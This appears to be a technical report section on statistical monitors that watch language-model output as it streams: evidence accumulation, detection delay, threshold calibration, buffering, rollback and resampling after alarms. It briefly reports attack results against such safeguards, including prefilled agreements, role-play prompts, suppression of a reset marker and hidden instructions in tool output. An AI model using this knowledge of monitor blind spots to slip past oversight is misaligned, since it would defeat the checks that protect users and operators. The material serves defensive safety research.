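### Adding up weak evidence

A threshold on single tokens misses a response in which many tokens look slightly suspicious but none looks very suspicious, as can happen with harmful instructions. *CUSUM* (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is a standard way to add up such evidence. It is one of the main methods in Xie, Zou and colleagues' survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021).

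The first step is to measure how common each score is before and after an onset. The figures in this example are invented:

| Score | Share of good tokens | Share of tokens after onset | Ratio | Evidence (log of ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 42% | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Medium | 11% | 33% | 3 | +1.1 |
| High | 5% | 25% | 5 | +1.6 |

The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the evidence from successive tokens can simply be summed. If ℓ_t is the evidence from token t, the running total is

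S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ℓ_t)

and the monitor raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h. In the following response, the onset is at token 5 and h is 4.6.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | low | medium | low | low | medium | medium | low | high | high |
| Evidence | −0.7 | +1.1 | −0.7 | −0.7 | +1.1 | +1.1 | −0.7 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Total | 0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

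The medium score at token 2 soon drops out of the total. No single token could trigger the alarm on its own, but after the onset, suspicious tokens raise the total faster than low scores reduce it. The alarm comes at token 9, a detection delay of four tokens.

The total never falls below zero, which matters in long responses. In this example, good tokens change the total by −0.38 on average and bad ones by +0.47. Without the floor, 1,000 good tokens would bring the total to about −380, and it would then take about 800 bad tokens to return it to zero.

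Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but delays correct ones. In one simulation by Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy signal shifted at observation 500 by a tenth of the signal's standard deviation, too little to see in a plot. CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later with a threshold of 2, but raised a false alarm at observation 112 when the threshold was 1.

A starting value for h is ln γ, which ensures an average of at least γ tokens of good text before a false alarm if the evidence values are right and the tokens are independent. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this result to decide when a reasoning model can stop thinking. The threshold of 4.6 in the example is ln 100, which permits an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens. That is far too many for a service that stops whole responses. Waiting times for a false alarm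 are roughly exponential, so a monitor that averaged exactly 100 tokens between false alarms would stop about 70% of good 120-token responses. Stopping only 1% of them would require an average of about 12,000 tokens between false alarms, which means raising h to 9.4 and collecting about twice as much evidence before every alarm.

CUSUM takes no account of how often onsets occur. A rule due to Albert Shiryaev does, and it produces a probability that an operator can compare with a cost threshold. Let p be the probability so far that the onset has happened, ρ the chance that a good token is followed by an onset, and L the ratio for the new token in the table of scores. The update is

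q = p + (1 − p)ρ

new p = qL / (qL + 1 − q)

The first line allows for an onset at this token, and the second accounts for the token's score. In Itkin's data, ρ is about 0.4%. Starting from zero, four high scores in a row raise p to 2%, 11%, 39% and 76%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the second high score is enough to justify stopping. Shiryaev's rule gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm if onsets are equally likely at every token and the ratios are correct.

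Neither rule helps much with one-token errors such as the false "1896". Xie and colleagues note that a plain threshold on each observation's evidence gives the best chance of catching a change the moment it happens. A service that needs to catch both invented dates and slowly developing harm may therefore work better with two alarms, with the false-alarm limit split between them.

CUSUM also raises too many false alarms if good text does not pull the total down. In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) summed a score based on next-token entropy and repeated phrases while a small model solved school mathematics problems. They first assumed that good text would average 0.15, and the monitor raised an alarm on 93% to 95% of all responses. After they measured the score on correct solutions and raised the baseline to 0.41, about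 60% of alarms were on failing responses, which made up 38% of all responses. The false-alarm rate was still above the intended 5% because the scores of successive tokens were correlated, so the theoretical guarantee did not apply.

### How fast an alarm can be

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved a limit on how quickly any such rule can react, in what *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes as the first theory of worst-case change detection. If false alarms must be at least γ tokens apart on average, the average detection delay in the worst case is at least about

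ln γ / D

D is the average evidence from each token after the onset, known as the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. The bound is the number of tokens needed to collect ln γ units of evidence at D per token. In the invented example D is 0.47, so with γ at 100 the average delay cannot be much below ten tokens, and the alarm after four was lucky. The formula becomes exact only as γ grows very large. CUSUM reaches the bound in that limit, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is optimal at every γ for independent observations, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025).

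Itkin applied this theory to invented statements. The test data were 2,700 generated answers from RAGTruth, where human annotators had marked unsupported passages, and 943 of the answers contained at least one. Each detector received 33 features per token: text statistics, signals of whether one text logically follows from another, and token log-probabilities. None were activations, so the results don't show how fast a probe on activations would be.

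Itkin estimated D at 3.5 for these features, so the bound for one false alarm per 100 tokens is 4.6 / 3.5, or 1.3 tokens. Real detectors with the same false-alarm rate were much slower:

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, token by token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, token by token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, plain threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
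| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

A recurrent network carries a summary of earlier tokens forward, so it can learn to accumulate evidence by itself. Both versions took an average of 11 to 13 tokens to react and caught under a third of the onsets of unsupported passages. If each miss counts as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay rises to between 56 and 66 tokens. The unsupported passages averaged only about 11 tokens, so the user would often have read a whole passage before the network caught it.

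The faster reactions came mainly from scoring each token better. Replacing the linear classifier with decision trees cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, while adding CUSUM to accumulate evidence across tokens cut it by another 4.5. The further gain from the recurrent network was within the noise. A developer with limited time would therefore do better to improve the score for each token before working on the rule that combines the scores.

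These tests also allowed a very high rate of false alarms. At one per 100 tokens, a good answer of about 120 tokens would contain more than one on average. These false alarms probably caused some of the missed onsets, because an alarm before the onset counted as a miss. The recurrent network with CUSUM caught 19% of onsets when Itkin allowed a false alarm every 50 tokens and 32% when he allowed one every 200. Tightening the limit further to suit a live service would eventually reduce the share of onsets caught.

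The gap between a delay of 1.3 tokens and one of 11.5 has two main causes. First, the network's score captured only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token, which alone raises the expected delay to 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two arises because formulas for long, independent sequences fit poorly when the answers are short and the scores strongly correlated. Recalibrating the score increased its evidence by only 12%, and adding features that compared the answer with five other samples from the same model did not change the delay.

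The estimate of 1.3 tokens is rough. Another way of measuring D gives 1.6, and correlated features carry less information than the formula assumes, so the true limit is probably higher. Itkin suggests that internal-state probes might provide better evidence. ToRA, which reads activations, had a median delay of five tokens, but it was tested on harmful content, not invented facts.

### Plain thresholds against sequential tests

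Sequential tests can also control the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm in a response, whatever its length. Sadhuka and colleagues start with 1 and, at each step, multiply by how much more likely the latest score is in a failing run than in a successful one. On successful runs, the product's expected value stays at 1, like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with £1. By *Ville's inequality*, the product then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so a threshold of 100 limits false alarms to at most 1% of successful runs.

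The guarantee holds only if the ratios are exact, and in practice researchers have to estimate them. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold using the highest value reached in each complete successful run. They tested the method on AI agents and a reasoning model, with separate verifier models scoring each step. Both parts of the method were useful on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The permitted false-alarm rate was 40%, much higher than a public service would accept.

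| Rule | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, threshold equal to the limit | 60% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratio, threshold from a version of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratio, threshold from whole runs | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, threshold from whole runs | 12% | 36% |

Calibrating on whole runs brought the false alarms below the limit. Accumulating evidence caught more than twice as many failures as a calibrated threshold on single scores. On a mathematics benchmark, stopping runs early in this way used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the original accuracy.

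Schirmer and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion when they compared the same method with a single calibrated threshold. On mathematics problems, the threshold was about as good at catching wrong answers as the comparable sequential test, and flagged them earlier, after about half of the solution. Part of the disagreement may arise because they averaged delay only over the failures that each monitor caught, which makes a test look slower if it also catches difficult failures late. A plain threshold is also easier to calibrate, since it does not require a separate model of the scores at each step.

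In these experiments, the choice of signal affected detection more than the choice of rule. With a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors using a verifier trained on mathematical reasoning caught more than 90% of wrong answers, while those using the model's own token probabilities caught about half. Monitors detected close to 100% of harmful conversations when they used a verifier trained to judge individual tokens on that kind of data. With a general-purpose safety model, tested on a different set of conversations, detection stayed below 80%.

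### How much data a claim needs

A monitor that raises no alarms on 300 good responses may still have a false-alarm rate well above zero. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no alarms would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The test therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. More generally, to support a rate α with no observed alarms, the number of good responses must be at least

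ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

| False-alarm rate to support | Good responses needed, if none raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same numbers apply when an operator sets the threshold at the highest score in the sample. They also apply to misses, so to support a claim that the miss rate is below 5%, the operator needs to test at least 59 bad responses and catch all of them. The responses have to be independent, so ten answers to the same prompt, or 1,000 tokens from one answer, don't count as ten or 1,000 separate tests.

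A calibration sample that meets the minimum size can still give a poor threshold. On a test of high-stakes requests, Gao had 69 good cases for calibration, and limiting false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence meant setting the threshold at the highest of their scores. The best monitor combined activations with features of the text and had an AUROC of 0.957. It flagged only 0.7% of good test cases, much less than the limit allowed, and caught 64% of the high-stakes ones. A larger sample would have permitted a lower threshold. In another test, on web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent good cases, too few to support even a 10% limit. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, which is why its false-alarm rate was zero.

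Using several detectors on the same response requires more calibration examples, because each detector adds a chance of a false alarm. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) convert each detector's score into a *p-value*, roughly the share of good calibration examples that score at least as high. They flag an answer if its smallest p-value is very low, or if several are fairly low. With three detectors and a limit of 5%, and leaving out a small safety margin, the smallest must be below 0.9%, the two smallest below 1.8%, or all three below 2.7%. With *n* calibration examples, a p-value can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), so no detector could raise the alarm alone with fewer than 109 examples.

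All these guarantees assume that future responses come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Gao tested this assumption on agents that might obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. With 100 good cases for calibration, the activation probe's false-alarm rate should have been below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On new tasks it was 18.7%, a result that would have had a probability of about 0.2% if the new tasks and the calibration cases had come from the same distribution. A second probe averaged the activations over the whole request and had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. At the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit, however, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

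Live services routinely break the assumption, for reasons that include users adapting to earlier answers, changes in the documents a model consults, and developers updating the model (Xie, 2026, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*). Xie proposes running change detection over the service's stream of completed interactions and suspending old guarantees when the detector signals a shift. An operator could apply this to the share of responses that raise an alarm, since a sudden rise means that either the outputs or the monitor's errors have changed.

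The threshold can need a large adjustment even when the model stays the same. In *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) set a threshold of 11.4 for one collection of mathematics problems, and 3 of 62 healthy solutions triggered an alarm. For a harder collection, they had to raise the threshold to 47.7 to get a similar rate, 14 of 299. They describe these thresholds as empirical settings, not guarantees. With only 62 healthy solutions in the first sample, the true false-alarm rate there could have been as high as 12%.

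## Choosing what happens after an alarm

After an alarm, the service can do anything from running a check that the user never notices to refusing and ending the conversation. These options differ mainly in how much harm a false alarm does, which is F in the threshold rule p > F/(F + M), where p is the chance of a bad output and M is the harm from a miss. Suppose a miss does 100 units of harm. If a false alarm leads to a refusal and does 20 units, the service should act when p exceeds 17%. If it leads to a short rewrite and does 1 unit, the service should act when p exceeds 1%. A milder action therefore lets the operator lower the threshold and miss fewer bad outputs, provided that the action actually removes them.

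| Action | What the user sees | What the service has to compute | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a second checker | Nothing, or a short pause | One run of the checker over the text so far | A fraction of a second |
| Roll back and rewrite a passage | A pause, or words that change on screen | The new passage | One good passage, usually replaced by another |
| Restart the answer | A longer wait, or an answer that disappears | A whole new answer | A good draft and the time it took |
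| Pass the request to another model | A notice, then that model's answer | The prompt and the answer, from scratch | The difference in quality between the models |
| Abstain | "I don't know" | Nothing more | A good answer |
| Cut off with a refusal | A fragment, then a refusal | Nothing more | A good answer, and often the conversation |

The actions near the top suit a monitor that raises many false alarms. Those near the bottom need a higher threshold, so an operator who uses them must accept more misses.

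### Text already on the screen

A user may copy text, or a program receiving the stream may act on it, before the service erases it from the screen. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, therefore checks each chunk before releasing it. Software that recognises a forbidden pattern just after sending the chunk that completes it has failed. This check can still let part of a pattern through. In one of Frost's examples, a rule forbids using both "color" and "shape" in the same response. The software withholds the chunk containing "shape", but the user has already received "color".

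A *hold-back buffer* keeps the latest part of the answer on the server. With a buffer of 64 tokens, the service releases token 1 only after the model has written token 65 and the monitor has scored it without an alarm. At 50 tokens per second, that delays the text by

64 / 50 = 1.28 seconds

The user waits for the 64-token buffer to fill only once, at the start. After that, text arrives at the normal speed, and when the model finishes, the service can release the last 64 tokens together. The complete answer arrives no later than it would without the buffer, and an answer shorter than 64 tokens appears all at once.

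The buffer hides an onset only if the alarm comes within those 64 tokens. Suppose a response turns harmful at token 101:

| Detection delay | Alarm at token | Last token released | Bad tokens the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 106 | 41 | 0 |
| 64 tokens | 165 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 tokens | 201 | 136 | 36 |

With the quick alarm, the buffer still holds 59 good tokens from before the onset. The service can release them if it can locate the onset; otherwise they are lost. The operator should base the buffer's length on the slow alarms rather than the typical delay. ToRA's median delay was five tokens, so a five-token buffer would expose some harmful text in nearly half of the responses ToRA caught.

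A buffer can also hold one sentence at a time, as in *SentGuard*. The paper simulates 160-token responses in 16 chunks, with a guard model that takes 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing the main model for every check added 576 milliseconds, while letting it write the next chunk during the check added only 36, at generation speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second, the first ten-token chunk would reach the user after about a quarter of a second, much sooner than with a 64-token buffer. But this buffer protects the user only if the guard flags a bad sentence as soon as it is complete. SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences, while flagging 7.41% of safe ones. If the first sentence was bad but only the second raised the alarm, the user would already have read the first.

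Some services let users see text before it has been checked, to reduce delay. NVIDIA gives developers an example configuration that sends tokens to the user immediately and checks them in chunks of 200, with 50 tokens of earlier text for context. At 50 tokens per second, a user could read for four seconds before the first check. Sending text first also rules out some repairs. AWS warns that its background mode doesn't support masking sensitive information, presumably because the information has already left the server.

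Holding text back can also reduce false alarms. According to *FreoStream* (2026), monitors block some sensitive but harmless content partly because they must judge a response without the words that come next. A sentence that names two dangerous chemicals may turn out to be a warning against mixing them. With a buffer, the service can wait for the end of the sentence before acting on an alarm, without showing the user the beginning in the meantime.

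Raising the alarm earlier would allow a shorter buffer. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to forecast whether the likely continuations are harmful, instead of detecting when the text has already become unsafe. Because the forecast may be wrong, this method works best with an action that does little damage to a good response.

### Asking a second checker

The mildest action is to have a slower, more accurate monitor read the flagged response. In the earlier example of a million responses, the first monitor raised 700 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Suppose the second monitor confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones. The service then acts on 630 bad responses and about 500 good ones, so 56% of its interventions are correct, up from 6.5%. The overall detection rate falls from 70% to 63%, because the second monitor can only cancel alarms. The operator can recover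 some of that loss by lowering the first monitor's threshold.

The 5% figure has to come from a test on good responses that the first monitor flagged. These look most like bad responses, so a second monitor that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary text may wrongly flag a far larger share of them. If both monitors react to the same keywords, the second adds very little.

The service also has to decide what the user sees during the check. It can stop releasing text while the model keeps writing. If the check takes half a second and clears the response, the user sees a half-second pause and then receives the 25 tokens written in the meantime. The service can instead keep releasing text, which avoids the pause but uses up 25 tokens of the buffer. A 64-token buffer then hides an onset only if the first alarm comes within 39 tokens of it.

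### Rolling back and rewriting a passage

If the second checker confirms the alarm, or there is no second checker, the service may still be able to keep most of the answer by rolling back. This takes little computation with a key-value cache, which stores an entry for each token, but some newer models, called state-space models, store a fixed-size summary of the text instead. *ReplaySSM* (2026) points out that there is no efficient way to undo an update to that summary. Serving software such as vLLM instead saves a copy of the summary for each token it may have to discard. A monitor that always rolled back to the start of a sentence would need only one copy per sentence.

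The passage also has to be inside the buffer, or the user will see it change. The second attempt has to be generated under different conditions, or the model may write the same passage again. Gupta and Kumar adjust the activations for this reason. Another option is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that gives less probable tokens a better chance of being chosen.

Retries also need a limit, because the model may keep failing at the same place. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) describes a code-generation system that checks each statement as the model completes it. After two consecutive failures at the same line, the system uses the model's uncertainty to look for a better place to return to. It also makes continuations that have already failed less likely, and limits total generation to 1,536 tokens, twice the maximum program length.

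Rollback does little harm after a false alarm, since the model will usually replace one good passage with another. It is much less suitable when the whole answer is based on a mistake, because the new passage has to fit the text before it.

### REVERSE: a marker for doubtful phrases

*Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these ideas in REVERSE, a system for models that describe images and answer questions about them. Such models often mention objects that are not in the picture.

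REVERSE adds three marker tokens to the model's vocabulary. One opens a phrase that can be checked against the picture, such as "a red cup". A "confident" marker closes a phrase that the picture supports, and an "unconfident" marker closes one that it doesn't. The training data contain 6.8 million question-answer pairs, about 2.9 million of which have deliberately wrong answers. Simple rules or a small OpenAI model produced the errors, and each wrong answer ends at the unconfident marker. The training loss excludes the words of the wrong phrase, so the model learns to put the marker after such phrases without learning to write them.

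At the end of each phrase, the software compares the probability of the unconfident marker with a threshold. The usual threshold is only 0.003 for the LLaVA models and 0.01 for Qwen2.5-VL, because the marker rarely becomes likely even after an invented object. If the probability is too high, the correction goes like this:

1. The software returns to the last confident marker, and the model writes the next phrase again.
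2. With each retry, the temperature rises by 0.1, up to 0.5 above its starting value.
3. The software adds a hint to the user's question, listing the phrases that may be incorrect.
4. After ten failures in the same place, it goes back to the last sentence boundary, since the cause may lie earlier.
5. After 50 attempts in total, it returns the answer with a notice that it found an error it could not correct.

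Wu and colleagues let the model repeat the rejected words because they found that banning them often ruled out words like "a" and "the" and made the text less fluent.

The results for LLaVA-v1.5, a seven-billion-parameter model, depended heavily on the threshold. The first two rows come from different collections of pictures, MS-COCO and AMBER, the third from AMBER alone, and the last two from HaloQuest, a set of difficult questions about images.

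| | Original model | Threshold 0.003 | Threshold 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object, MS-COCO | 50.0% | 37.0% | 13.6% |
| Captions with an invented object, AMBER | 36.4% | 30.4% | 10.2% |
| Objects in the picture that the caption mentions | 51.0% | 52.2% | 26.9% |
| Correct on questions with too little information | 10.7% | 26.9% | 58.8% |
| Correct on visually difficult questions | 39.5% | 31.5% | 18.7% |

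At the usual threshold, the captions contained fewer invented objects and covered slightly more of the picture. At the stricter one, they mentioned only about half as many of the real objects. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 36.4% to 10.2%, but much of that drop came from captions mentioning fewer objects. The share of mentioned objects that were invented fell less, from 7.8% to 4.0%.

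The same caution improved results on questions that had no good answer and worsened them on questions that did. Some of the improvement came from automatically prompting the model again when REVERSE produced a blank answer, with an instruction to point out false premises or missing information. Rewriting brought no benefit on yes-or-no questions, where there is only one other answer to try.

On AMBER, the special training alone hardly changed the share of captions with an invented object, which was 36.3%. Adding the retries lowered it to 30.5%. The hint barely changed that figure but raised coverage by 1.2 percentage points.

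The software went back at least once in 63% of 1,004 captions. Without retries, only 36.3% of captions contained an invented object, so at least four in ten of the captions it interrupted had nothing to correct. These false alarms did little harm. Wu and colleagues found no case in which a retry replaced a real object with an invented one, although retries lowered coverage from 53.2% to 51.0% before the hint restored part of the loss. The other 37% of captions triggered no alarm, so rollback could not correct the 5.1% of objects in them that were invented.

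Checking the marker's probability takes little computation, so almost all the extra computation comes from the retries. Fifty retries of a five-token phrase would take 250 forward passes, more than twice as many as writing a 100-token caption. The software can reuse the cache for the picture and the original question. But the hint comes between the question and the answer, so whenever the hint changes, the model has to process the kept part of the answer again, which it can do in a single pass.

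### Restarting the answer

Rollback needs a good opening to return to. If the first sentence already agrees to a harmful request, the service can delete the whole draft and sample again from the prompt, or the model can learn to start again by itself. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a reset marker when a response becomes unsafe, followed by a new response. The service shows only the new response. The model can still draw on the abandoned draft while it writes, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

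The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned from examples of an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe response. After this stage, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model reset on only 0.2% of harmful prompts. In the second, the model learned from pairs of responses to prefer resetting over completing an unsafe response, and completing a safe response over resetting and then producing an unsafe one.

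After both stages, 1.5% of Llama's responses to 1,033 harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 5.3% for a model trained on the same data without resets. For Gemma, a smaller model, the rates were 6.1% with resets and 10.6% without. These figures may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the guard model that judged the responses had also selected the training examples.

The method helped more when an attacker wrote the first words of the response, such as an agreement to help. This attack succeeded 85.0% of the time on the ordinary Llama model and 2.6% of the time on the one that could reset. Long role-playing prompts still succeeded 37% of the time, down from 84%. An attack designed to suppress the reset marker succeeded 21% of the time.

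Most of the resets were probably unnecessary. Llama reset on 49.9% of the harmful prompts and Gemma on 60.6%, while the ordinary models gave unsafe responses on only 5.3% and 10.6%. If Llama's drafts would have been unsafe about as often as the ordinary model's responses, roughly nine in ten of its resets were unnecessary. In one case, the first draft had already declined to write a tutorial on fake news, and the model reset and declined again. When Zhang and colleagues made resets much rarer by subtracting 20 from the marker's logit, the share of unsafe responses only doubled, to about 3%.

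On these prompts, resetting delayed the first useful token by an average of one second and reduced useful tokens per second by about 12%. Subtracting 5 from the marker's logit, which works like raising an alarm threshold, removed most of that slowdown and left safety about the same. The models almost never reset on ordinary prompts, so the needless resets fell mainly on harmful requests, where replacing one refusal with another makes little difference to the user.

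A restart is harder to combine with streaming than a rollback. It can come at any point and discards everything written before it, so a 64-token buffer hides the discarded draft only if the restart comes within the first 64 tokens. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a more limited correction, in which the model writes one marker for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to remove, so the model can keep a good opening.

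Training a model to correct itself can also make it worse at other tasks. Zhang and colleagues found no clear loss on a general test of helpfulness. But *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* reports that a model trained on data made with an earlier backtracking method did worse than the standard version. A stronger model compared their answers and preferred the backtracking model's only 28.2% of the time. An external monitor avoids this risk because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

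### Another model, no answer or a refusal

A new attempt by the same model may go wrong in the same way, so the service can instead pass the request to a different model, as Anthropic does with some blocked requests to Claude Fable 5. According to an announcement quoted by Constellation Research, the user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer. The new model can't use the first one's cache, so it must process the whole conversation again. Anthropic bills the two attempts separately, with a credit for the lost cache. The user still gets an answer after a false alarm, so false alarms do fairly little harm if the second model is nearly as good. For a harmful request, the second model also has to be safer, or less able to help with it.

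Abstention saves the computation that the rest of the answer would have taken. It suits questions of fact, where a wrong answer can do more damage than none and the user can look elsewhere. The service can also keep part of the answer. In the Forth Bridge example, it could keep the first two sentences and stop before the date. It could also show the whole answer with a warning, as REVERSE does after its last attempt. A warning makes a false alarm almost harmless, but the user still sees any real error, and a warning would be no use for dangerous instructions.

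Ending the response with a refusal is the most disruptive option. When a classifier stops a stream from Claude, Anthropic's interface returns the text written so far, a stop reason of "refusal" and a category such as "cyber". The developer must then reset the conversation's context before continuing, so after a false alarm the user can lose earlier work as well as the answer. Anthropic charges for the tokens streamed before the block. For requests blocked before any output, it charges only in certain categories, including biology, where it reports its lowest false-alarm rates.

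A refusal is easiest to justify when a single miss would be very serious, because it produces no new text that the monitor might fail to catch. With a rewrite, a restart or a second model, the chance of a miss grows with every attempt.

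## How much resampling helps, and when it makes things worse

How quickly that chance grows depends on how often the model gets the prompt wrong. Suppose a service discards every flagged answer and samples again until one isn't flagged. If the model usually answers the prompt well, this removes most bad answers and rarely takes more than one extra attempt. But if the model usually gets it wrong, retrying mainly gives bad answers more chances to go unflagged.

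### The bad share of accepted answers

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a prompt is bad, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The monitor *accepts* an answer if it raises no alarm, so it accepts a share 1 − f of good answers and 1 − d of bad ones. Its chance of accepting an attempt is

a = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − d)

The second term is the bad answers that the monitor misses, so the bad share of accepted answers is

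p(1 − d) / a

Every attempt has the same chance, a, of being the last. The service therefore needs 1/a attempts on average, just as rolling a six takes six throws on average. For a monitor with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the results are:

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Good and accepted | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Bad and accepted | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
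| Chance of acceptance, a | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Bad share of accepted answers | 3.6% | 75% |
| Average attempts | 1.19 | 2.78 |

For both prompts, retrying divides the odds of a bad answer by three. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 27, and odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. In general, retrying multiplies the odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f), regardless of the number of attempts. Allowing more attempts makes the user more likely to get an answer but doesn't improve the accepted answers.

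Retrying lowers the share of bad answers by p(1 − p)(d − f)/a, so it helps only if the monitor flags bad answers more often than good ones (d > f). Retrying has no effect on that share if d equals f, and increases it if d is lower than f, which could happen on a topic where the monitor reacts mostly to harmless keywords. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, also found that the benefit of this kind of sampling depends on the difference between the two rates.

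An operator can further reduce the odds that an accepted answer is bad by requiring several monitors to accept it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formulas for AI agents that check each step of their work, and shows that the factor applies once per check if their errors are independent. Two monitors like the one above would divide the odds by nine, leaving 50% of accepted answers bad when p is 0.9. This would take 6.2 attempts on average, because good answers must also pass both monitors.

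### One hard prompt in nine

Operators often know the share of bad answers over all prompts but not p, the chance of a bad answer, for each prompt. Suppose two services each give bad answers on 10% of first attempts. In the even service, p is 0.1 for every prompt. In the uneven one, p is 0.9 for one prompt in nine and zero for the rest. The two look the same after one attempt, because in both the monitor accepts 81 good answers and 3 bad ones out of 100 and flags the other 16. With unlimited retries, 3.6% of the even service's final answers are bad. In the uneven service, 75% of the final answers to the prompts with p of 0.9 are bad. Those prompts are one ninth of the total, so 8.3% of all its final answers are bad, only a sixth less than the original 10%.

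A limit on attempts reduces the damage. If the service makes up to N attempts and then abstains, it delivers a bad answer with probability

p(1 − d)/a × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

On the p = 0.9 prompt, the service returns a bad answer 27% of the time with one attempt and 55% of the time with up to three. Allowing up to three attempts cuts abstentions from 64% to 26%, but three quarters of the additional answers are bad.

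The next table shows what happens to 1,000 requests sent to the uneven service. The service retries only the requests that still have no accepted answer.

| Attempt | Requests still waiting | Share that are hard prompts | Good answers gained | Bad answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 11% | 810 | 30 |
| 2 | 160 | 44% | 86 | 19 |
| 3 | 54 | 84% | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 30 | 97% | 3 | 8 |

Easy prompts drop out quickly because their answers are always good and the monitor accepts 90% of them. After two alarms, most of the remaining prompts are hard. If one bad answer does as much harm as four good answers do good, the second attempt does slightly more good than harm, with 86 units of benefit and 77 of harm. The third attempt gives 12 units of benefit and 49 of harm.

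A limit on attempts is useful because the service doesn't know p for each prompt, and repeated alarms are evidence that the prompt is hard. If it did know p, a limit of two or three attempts would make little sense. Every attempt at the same prompt has the same chance of producing a good answer or a missed bad one, so, ignoring compute, either all of them are worth making or none is.

### What discarded attempts cost

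For each accepted answer, the service discards 1/a − 1 attempts on average. With 500-token answers, the extra tokens are:

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded attempts per accepted answer | 0.19 | 1.78 |
| Extra tokens if every attempt runs to the end | 95 | 889 |
| Extra tokens if the alarm stops it a fifth of the way through | 19 | 178 |

Stopping early avoids four fifths of the waste. It doesn't change which answers the monitor accepts, as long as the monitor flags the same ones it would have flagged at the end. The delay is uneven across users, which the average doesn't show. At 50 tokens per second and p = 0.1, 84% of users wait no longer than usual, while the other 16% wait at least ten more seconds if attempts run to the end, or at least two more if they stop early.

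Every attempt also has to be checked. A probe adds very little computation, but when Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, check its own steps in an arithmetic task, each check used 0.874 times as many tokens as the step. At 1.19 attempts per accepted answer, checking at that rate would bring the total to 2.2 times the tokens of a single unchecked answer.

Rollback is attractive mainly because resampling short passages can take much less computation than resampling whole answers. In the same task, GPT-6 Astra had to complete 16 consecutive steps and got each wrong about 4.9% of the time, so only about 45% of complete chains should be correct. Checking only at the end would take an average of 2.2 attempts at the whole chain, while checking every four steps would take an average of 1.2 attempts per segment. If a check takes as much computation as one step, the formula of Zhao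 and colleagues gives a total equivalent to 38 steps when checking only at the end and 24.4 when checking every four steps. They measured 24.2 for the latter. Their checker was a program that caught every error, so these figures don't account for misses or false alarms.

### The limit in computer programs

The best-known account of the limit on resampling comes from programming, where *unit tests* take the place of the monitor. These tests run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if the tests sometimes accept a wrong program, no amount of resampling can raise accuracy above the share of accepted programs that are correct.

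Papers in this literature label errors the opposite way from this report. Stroebl and colleagues count passing the tests as a positive result, so they call a wrong program that passes a "false positive", which is a miss in this report. They call a correct program that fails a "false negative", which is a false alarm in this report.

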